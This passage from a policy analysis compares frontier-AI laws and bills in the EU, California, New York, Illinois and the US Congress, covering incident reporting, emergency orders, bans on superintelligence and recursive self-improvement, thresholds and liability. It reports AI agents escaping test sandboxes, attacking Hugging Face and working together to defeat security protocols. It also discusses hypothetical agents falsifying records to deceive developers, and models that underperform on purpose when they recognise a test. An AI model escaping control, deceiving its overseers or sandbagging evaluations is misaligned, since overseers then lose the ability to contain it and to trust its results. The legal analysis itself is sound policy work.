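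The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in August it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. By then, OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of the attack on Hugging Face, according to Euractiv. California found that the attack fell below its own reporting threshold.

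The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic Virkkunen described was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

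On 9 October the panel of scientists held a special meeting about what the European Commission called "incidents of loss of control of models". That description fits the Code's broad definition, although both companies stopped their agents. The scientists warned that laboratories were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report.

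Bloomberg's sources say formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December, Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" so far. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

### Does the Act apply to testing?

The Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that this exclusion appears in both the definition of a general-purpose model and the article on the Act's scope. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests.

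An anonymous Commission official said that the AI Office would not police testing, but that the AI Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating such incidents instead as failures to assess risk properly during internal research.

Scannell has the stronger case on the wording of the exclusion, which makes no exception for escapes. The Commission can point out that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", and that recital 110 describes systemic risks as arising throughout a model's life. But Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition, and an unreleased model still in development does not. The Commission's position would be stronger if a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe, because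 the exclusion ends when a model goes on the market. The Anthropic incidents involved several models, one of them purely internal, so the answer may differ by model.

According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen has said that Europe's existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents. If Scannell is right, those rules do not cover the stage at which the worst incidents so far have happened.

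### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

The American state laws require a large developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but not to conclude that the remaining risk is low enough. A company that signs the EU Code must reach that conclusion for each model, defend it in writing to a regulator, and hold the model back until it can.

The developer still judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The Code sets no acceptable probability of losing control, so a lax developer could set generous tiers and pass its own test. But it would have to justify those tiers to the AI Office, which can reject the justification.

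Outsiders may see less of what companies report in Europe than in California. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office but publish summaries only where necessary to manage systemic risk, so a watchdog might find it harder to catch a company breaking its promises. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the AI Office's staff, and only 40 of the 140 worked on AI safety when Agence Europe reported the figures. They may also have little time to review a model before its release, because a company can deliver its Model Report on release day, or up to 15 working days later if it has sent an interim report and the Office believes it is acting in good faith.

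## Which proposals target loss of control directly?

SB 53 counts a model's escape from control as a catastrophic risk only if the harm could exceed the law's thresholds for casualties or damage. Several American proposals since September 2025, none of which has become law, rely less on such thresholds. One would have the government test models for signs that they might escape control, and another would ban superintelligence along with any system that might lead to it.

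### Federal tests for loss of control

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would require anyone who develops a system using more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

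The department would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term includes loss of control, scheming, use as a weapon by an adversary and threats to critical infrastructure, but also serious damage to civil liberties, competition or labour markets, and it covers attempts as well as completed incidents.

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" by listing seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough, and only the last mentions harm. Some are what most researchers mean by loss of control, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism or pursuing goals that people did not intend. Others are much milder. A system qualifies if it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", so a shop's chatbot that offered a forbidden discount would meet the definition.

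Such a broad definition would be unworkable as a ground for punishment, but here the department would mainly use it to decide what to look for. The results could be hard to interpret, because a high rate of "loss-of-control scenarios" might mean that a model resists shutdown or that it ignores instructions about answer length.

The bill bans the release of a model only if its developer refuses to take part or to supply information, so a company could still sell a model that did very badly in the tests. The fine for breaking the rules is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

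The senators mainly want the programme to produce evidence. Within 360 days of the law's enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The California experts also argue for rules that produce evidence, but under the senators' programme officials would run the tests themselves instead of relying on what companies publish.

Hawley and Blumenthal are also more open about extreme risks than California's legislators were. They want the department to help Congress determine whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity", and to draft options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. To count as superintelligence under the bill, an AI must have all of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it does:

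- it can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended settings;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains;
- it could potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the referral as the latest action.

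### The FRONTIER Act and emergency orders

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Large developers would have to write and carry out plans for addressing risks before releasing new models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). They would also report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The draft also covered workforce changes and cybersecurity, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

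Seven weeks later the same legislators introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. Its definition of a critical safety incident is wider because it includes any "loss of control of such model", whereas in California loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face might well have qualified under the FRONTIER Act, although neither the bill nor SB 53 defines loss of control.

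The duties grow with the size of the company. Any developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. A "large" developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. This definition would cover some laboratories that SB 53's revenue threshold misses, but not those with almost no revenue.

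The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, which Illinois's auditors do not have to do.

Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion and it has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of ten, so two honest assessors could easily reach opposite verdicts. The test also allows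 a model to pose more risk if its expected benefits are larger.

If a catastrophe followed, victims could sue the assessors only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it removes one reason to be careful. The main check would be the Commerce Department's duty to revoke the licence of an assessor that missed serious failings.

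In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company. An assessor that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, and the procedure would then run as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, without warning the company if there is no time. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
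3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only after finding that the danger still exists.

A company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. A mistaken order might therefore stop a company's main product for six weeks before any judge considered it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could mean up to ten years in prison.

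Because these powers cover development and internal use, they would apply during testing, when the worst incidents of 2026 happened. But the Secretary would still have to find a risk of harm on the scale set by SB 53, and the attack on Hugging Face might not have met that standard.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Trump administration did not have to follow any procedure like this when it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026. Under the bill it would have to, although it might avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

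The FRONTIER Act has been before House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, planned to introduce a rival AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Their bill would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers and require companies to build the technical means to slow or shut down their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). SB 1047 contained a similar requirement. Such a requirement complements emergency powers well, since an order to stop a model is of little use if the company cannot carry it out.

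Anthropic proposed a draft bill in October that would let the government block a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The company, which had been wary of early court orders under SB 1047, now accepts some government power to act before harm occurs, but the imminence requirement keeps that power narrow. A regulator might be unable to block a model even when confident that another year of improvement would make it uncontrollable, and gradual loss of control might never count as imminent.

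California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, introduced only this month, would also let the state issue emergency suspension orders. The state would assign the evaluators who examine a company's models. Under the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law, the company chooses its own assessor or auditor, which gives one that wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. AB 1 would remove that incentive, but the state would need enough qualified evaluators.

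### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity," Sanders said. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he also compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl disaster or a pandemic, so extinction is not the only harm he cites.

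Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that a system would qualify if it either exceeded human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, require all three of their characteristics together.

The sponsors' first description set an even lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matched people would have been illegal, and some would say that the best current models already do so. The second test is hard to apply because nobody can safely test whether a machine is able to overthrow humanity. Officials would have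 to infer that from lesser abilities.

The bill addresses those lesser abilities directly. It also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
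- deceive people;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or use a system with any of these traits. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then submit plans to the department before starting work and need its approval before release. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

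| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Loss of control, scheming, weapons and other harms | Catastrophic risk, including evading control | Superintelligence and its precursors |
| What brings a system or company under the rules | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for larger companies | What the system can do |
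| Main duty | Take part in federal tests | Disclose risks and, for larger companies, follow a plan and accept outside checks | Do not build or keep banned systems |
| Who decides | Energy Department tests, Congress chooses what follows | Licensed assessors and the Commerce Secretary | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Status | In a Senate committee | In House committees | Introduced, with little chance in this Congress |

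*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the ban would cover systems people already use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the ban's sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of banned traits. The article also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

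Casar had told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. This answers the charge that he wants to ban AI in general, but not Reason's narrower point about the leading models. The supporters' stronger reply is that the bill is meant to cover those models. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model after making it safe.

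Removing those capabilities may be impractical, because a model that can write good software can also write software for training AI models. A developer could hardly remove the second skill without damaging the first. If officials applied the list literally, they would probably have to take the best coding models off the market. Reason is right about the wording, although someone who thinks those models are dangerous may consider withdrawing them justified.

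Employees of the leading laboratories are among the bill's supporters. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that on the current path an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome". Other advocates of regulation think the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. He accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and has wanted an AI agency since he testified to the Senate in 2023. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for something more measured.

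The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause until such an agreement exists. They have a point, because a pause in one country reduces the danger only if developers elsewhere do not catch up and take the same risks.

### Why is recursive self-improvement hard to define?

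Casar has since turned to a narrower goal, banning recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November, the day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, he posted "Ban RSI". He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican votes.

SB 1047 and SB 53 depend on how much harm a model might do. A ban on recursive self-improvement would instead forbid a way of building models, whatever harm they were likely to do. Such a ban suits people who fear that AI could improve too quickly for anyone to keep control of it. By the time a regulator could show that a particular model might kill 50 people, its successors might already be beyond control. Regulators would also not need to estimate the chance of a disaster. However, the ban might stop a great deal of harmless and useful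 research.

Lawmakers would first have to define recursive self-improvement. Asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders, but Reason notes that the bill uses the term only once and never defines it. The closest thing to a definition is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and "greatly" is hard to measure. If a law set the threshold at twice the normal speed, METR's estimate for Anthropic would be too uncertain to determine with confidence whether the company had crossed it.

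Deciding how much human involvement should exempt research from a ban is just as hard. If a law banned only research that AI systems did entirely by themselves, a company could evade it by paying an engineer to approve every experiment without reading it. If the law banned any use of AI in AI research, a programmer could not ask a chatbot to find a mistake in a training program. A sensible rule would fall between the two, but companies divide work between people and machines in many ways, and the division changes every few months.

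The word "self" is also ambiguous. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence refers to an AI that can modify or enhance "its own functions". An AI that designed a more capable successor without modifying itself might not fit that definition, even though most researchers expect recursive self-improvement to happen this way.

Drafters also have to choose between banning an ability and banning its use. An ability is easier to test for, but banning it would affect every customer who wanted the model for something else. Banning only its use would not affect those customers, but officials would need to know what was happening inside the laboratories.

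California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, limits the computing used for AI research. Computing power can be counted, and companies already track it because it is expensive. A limit slows research without anyone having to prove that an AI system is improving itself. But inspectors would have to separate research from the ordinary work of training and running products, which uses the same machines. More efficient methods would also let a company do more research within the same limit.

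### Who would set the rules, Washington or the states?

In a December 2025 executive order, Trump directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also asked officials to draft a law for Congress that would set a uniform national policy. A president cannot preempt state laws by executive order, so companies still have to obey laws such as SB 53 unless Congress passes a law that overrides them or a court strikes them down.

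The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the blocked laws included rules on training, evaluation and the conditions for releasing a model. States could still have regulated how people use AI after its release or applied general laws to it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers.

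The idea was unpopular with some of Trahan's allies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that she had already received "significant pushback" over it.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower but has no end date. It prevents states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover existing laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws it is aimed at. California, New York and Illinois would lose most of what they have enacted on frontier models, though California's whistleblower protections might survive because they fall outside the three areas the clause covers.

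The clause would largely spare Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, even though that was the law Trump disliked most. The law does not concern catastrophic risk, so it falls outside all three areas.

The FRONTIER Act might also affect the two California bills differently. It would block AB 1's provision for outside evaluators, which is clearly a form of auditing. SB 27's limit on computing could survive under the clause's wording because it is not a form of disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, although a company might still argue in court that it conflicted with the federal system. The Great American draft would probably have blocked both.

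Supporters of a single national standard say it would avoid different rules in each state. OpenAI made this argument against SB 1047. The argument is reasonable for frontier models in particular, because a dangerous model can spread across state borders instantly and a company can hardly train a separate version for each state. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and can negotiate with other governments.

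The FRONTIER Act would also give the public more protection than SB 53. It provides for yearly audits, outside assessment of the largest companies' precautions, emergency orders, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could receive incident reports and help enforce the law. A company in a state without its own law would have to follow the same rules as one in California.

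However, any weakness in the federal law would apply nationwide. For example, the Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If more efficient methods let companies build dangerous models with less computing power, the federal rules would not cover those models, and states could not require their developers to publish a risk plan. Only Congress could lower the threshold, and it has passed none of the federal bills described here, whereas three states acted within two years of Newsom's veto.

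The FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules it removes, which makes it much better for anyone worried about catastrophe than a federal law that only removed them. But the replacements would depend on federal officials being willing to use them. Only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order, and President Trump, who can dismiss the Secretary at will, has called AI safety concerns a "hoax".

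## Do the legal definitions fit the risk?

A frontier AI law protects people only from events that its definitions cover. The definitions in SB 1047 and SB 53 fit a terrorist's bioweapon or a sudden cyberattack fairly well. They fit less well for a leading model trained with relatively little computing power, an escape that injures nobody, AI research that stays inside a company, a gradual loss of control, and a foreign model that anyone can download.

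### A leading model below the compute threshold

Suppose a large company trains one of the year's best models with 8 × 10^25 operations. This is realistic, because Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Other companies use far more. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26, the highest estimate for any model.

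A model whose initial training uses 8 × 10^25 operations falls short of SB 53's threshold of 10^26. But the company must also count any later training it does, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good results on tasks). Another 3 × 10^25 operations would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would then count as a frontier model.

Counting later training may not change the answer for Claude. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figures already include that training. A reply notes that Kaplan was writing about "most" Claude models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations.

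If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer, but most duties under SB 53 concern particular frontier models. The company would not have to publish a transparency report for a smaller model or report a critical safety incident involving it, however capable the model was. The exception is the whistleblower chapter, which in AGORA's copy of the law refers to "foundation models" of any size, so a frontier developer's safety staff can also report a catastrophic risk from a small model.

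SB 1047 would not have covered the model either, even if a state agency had later lowered the compute threshold, because the bill also had a cost threshold of $100 million. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, training would cost $80 million. New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold as California. The EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk, because its 8 × 10^25 training operations are eight times the AI Act's threshold.

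More efficient training widens the gap. According to a guess in the same reply to backslashN, recent methods get about three times as much out of each operation. If that is right, a developer using 8 × 10^25 operations could now match a model that would previously have needed 2.4 × 10^26.

### An escape that injures nobody

Now suppose that an agent in a hacking test gets out of its sandbox, enters another company's systems and copies some data, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Since the agent has injured nobody and done no catastrophic damage, only SB 53's clause on deception could make this a critical safety incident. All of these conditions must hold:

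- the model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer;
- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior";
- the way it happens demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deception must be against the agent's developer. An agent that left through an unguarded connection may have deceived nobody, and one that tricked only the other company's staff would not qualify. If the agent falsified its own records, it probably meets the first two conditions. Even if the exclusion for evaluations does not cover a hacking test, someone would have to show that the episode made a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely.

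SB 1047 set a lower bar, since an incident only had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. The California Legislature listed autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls among the ways this could happen. A sandbox escape fits both. But a developer could argue that the escape only revealed a danger that was already there, and so did not increase the risk. That argument would be weaker if the agent had stolen passwords that it or someone else could use again.

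New York's law covers the same four kinds of incident as California's, so its shorter deadline would make no difference here. The EU's code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to testing.

California's government has noticed the problem. In September 2026, Governor Newsom said that part of the background to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) was that AI agents had worked together to defeat companies' security protocols. Two months later he published recommendations for mandatory standards, including wider incident reporting and authority to shut models down. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions dozens of escapes from test environments.

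### A model that does AI research inside the company

A company could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, never release it, and run thousands of copies to design its next model. Under SB 53, the unreleased model would be a frontier model because the definition depends on training, not release. The company would have to give the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, but would not have to publish a transparency report.

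It is less clear what the assessment has to cover. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a model to do something like help with a weapon, carry out an attack or evade control. A model that does research at its developer's request has done none of these things. The greater danger is that its successor will do one of them.

A lawyer could argue that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes the successor, because using one frontier model can create such a risk if it contributes to an incident involving "a frontier model", which need not be the same one. But a company that wanted a short assessment could choose the narrower reading, that both must be the same model. On either reading, SB 53 does not limit how much research the model may do or how fast.

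SB 1047 would have been stricter. It exempted only uses of a model exclusively related to "the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model" from its pre-release duties, and designing a different model does not qualify. The company therefore could not have gone ahead if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It would also have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of starting.

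SB 1047's exemption might have covered a model that helped with its own further training, but it would not have covered one that designed a successor. The bill might therefore have treated literal self-improvement more leniently than the design of successors, which is the form most researchers expect self-improvement to take.

The EU's AI Act may not cover a purely internal model at all, because it excludes research and development. The Governor of California has recommended caps on recursive self-improvement. Such caps would fill a gap that better risk assessments cannot.

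### A gradual loss of control

Suppose that over fifteen years, hospitals, power companies and government departments hand most of their decisions to AI systems. The systems follow instructions and break no laws, but eventually few people understand the work well enough to take it back.

SB 53 does not cover harm that results from people handing control to AI. The harm must arise from "a single incident", and in this case there isn't one. No model has evaded control either, because people gave it away. The single-incident rule can exclude even a large number of deaths. If twenty separate accidents each killed 40 people, 800 people would die, but none of the accidents would pass the law's threshold.

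Without the single-incident rule, a popular product that caused 100 million users to lose $10 of property each would do $1 billion in damage and might count as a catastrophic risk. The rule also makes it easier to establish what caused the harm.

SB 1047 had no such requirement, and its last category covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. A court might have stretched this to include a society's inability to manage without AI. The court would then have had to decide which of many models had caused or materially enabled the harm, and probably no particular one had.

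The EU code's definition of loss of control also fits poorly. Engineers might still be able to switch off every system in the example, although the hospitals would stop working if they did. The AI Act's broader definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to society as a whole, fits somewhat better.

Changing the thresholds in a frontier law would do little about this problem. Rules on how organisations use AI would do more. They could, for example, require hospitals to keep enough trained staff to work without it. Newsom's argument that regulation should consider how AI is used is much stronger here than it is for biological weapons, where it is weak.

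### Open weights from abroad

On its wording alone, California's SB 53 would require a transparency report from a foreign developer that published the weights of a model it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If the developer's revenue was high enough, it would also need a frontier AI framework. The law does not limit "frontier developer" to American companies, and publishing weights counts as deploying a model because it makes the model available to others to use, modify or copy.

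Enforcement would be much harder. California's Attorney General could sue, but a company with no staff, customers or property in the state might ignore the judgment. Even a company that paid the fine could not recall the copies.

California might then look to a local company that downloads and modifies the model. Suppose a start-up in San Francisco removes the safeguards by fine-tuning the model with 10^22 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the start-up has used one ten-thousandth of that amount. It would probably owe no duties as a frontier developer, although it had made the model more dangerous. SB 1047 would also have exempted it, because the bill's compute threshold for fine-tuning was 3,000 times what the start-up used.

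The EU is better placed to deal with foreign developers. The AI Act requires a foreign developer whose model poses systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open, and the Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model from the market. These rules give developers that want European customers a reason to comply, but they don't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

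### Why drafters count operations, revenue and casualties

Legislators can't measure a model's danger directly, so they rely on things they can count. Training compute is useful because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and because more compute has usually produced more capable models. A high threshold also exempts almost every business that uses AI.

Compute is harder for outsiders to check. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology, when reviewing the definitions, to aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify. But about half of the notable models that Our World in Data covers have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them could have treated exempt models as covered.

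Revenue thresholds protect small companies from the cost of compliance. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue is a good indication of whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is a poor guide to what the company's models can do. It also lags, because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028.

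Casualty and damage thresholds limit a law to catastrophes, so it doesn't cover ordinary accidents or every faulty chatbot. But they require developers to forecast harm, and SB 53, which covers "foreseeable and material" risks, does not specify how likely that harm must be. A 10% chance of killing 51 people means about five expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000. A developer could call the first risk material and dismiss the second as too remote.

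### Alternatives to a compute threshold

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. For example, a law might apply to any model that can break out of a standard sandbox, however much computation its training used. This would cover the leading model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and exempt a huge but harmless one. But a developer would not know before training whether the law applied, and models that recognise a test may perform worse on purpose. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

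Kaplan discusses a simpler measure called pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

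A law could also define covered developers by their spending. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan proposal, House Bill 4668, that applies to organisations that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and put $5 million or more into one model. This would cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers, which SB 53's revenue threshold largely exempts. An efficient developer could still stay below the limits. Companies would also have to check another definition for each state that writes its own version.

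A law could also regulate the company as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would show far more about internal research than a count of operations for each model.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how such accounting might work. Each company would log the purpose and chip-hours of every job on its machines and publish totals. In the paper's example, research to make models more capable falls from 66% of computing power to 20% after the company agrees to slow down. A company could cheat by labelling research as customer service. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method could not withstand this, but think stronger audits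 could limit the error to about 6%.

A combination would probably work best. Spending could determine which companies officials supervise, and tests could determine which of their models need the strictest safeguards. Compute would still be useful as an early warning, since models can't be tested before they exist. This approach would do little about gradual loss of control or weights that a foreign developer had already published.

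### Are the penalties large enough?

The fines in the American state laws are small compared with the harms those laws specify. The EU sets no minimum amount of damage, so only the size of its fine can be compared with the American ones.

| Law | Property damage in the definition | Maximum fine for a first violation | Fine as a share of that damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, if training cost about $100 million | $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
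| SB 1047, if training cost $1 billion | $500 million | $100 million | 20% |
| SB 53 | $1 billion | $1 million | 0.1% |
| New York and Illinois | $1 billion | $1 million | 0.1% |
| EU AI Act, for a company with a turnover of €10 billion | No figure | €300 million | Not applicable |

For a disaster with 51 victims, a $1 million fine under SB 53 is less than $20,000 per victim. The comparison is a little unfair because the law punishes companies for failing to disclose risks or follow their frameworks, not for causing the disaster. A company could also be fined for several violations, and victims could still sue under other laws.

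A fairer test is whether breaking the law would save a company more than the fine. Reporting an incident is cheap, so a $1 million fine may be enough to make a company report, especially if hiding the incident would also damage its reputation. Delaying a major model for a month to comply with a framework could cost far more. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about $1 million every 13 minutes.

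SB 1047's fines would have grown with the cost of training, which suits an industry whose spending is rising quickly. But a developer that trained an equally dangerous model for half the money would have halved its maximum fine.

### Why lawsuits cannot deter the largest harms

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so that it takes precautions whenever they cost less than the harm they prevent. This fails when the harm is larger than everything the company owns.

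Suppose a company has assets of $50 billion, and each year its models have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth the cost to society, but not to the company. Even if the disaster were ten times as large, the company's expected loss would be the same, because the company would be bankrupt either way.

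SB 1047 would have made it harder for a company to reduce its liability artificially. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying, for instance by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with no money. Contracts that shifted liability to customers would have been void. These provisions would have increased the money victims could recover, but only up to what the whole group owned.

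In the extreme case of extinction, the threat of damages gives a company no additional reason to prevent the harm, because nobody would be left to sue. The company's managers have a strong reason to be careful because they would die too, but they may underestimate the danger or believe that a competitor will take the same risk anyway.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial solution in 2024. He would let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while the company still existed and people could still sue it.

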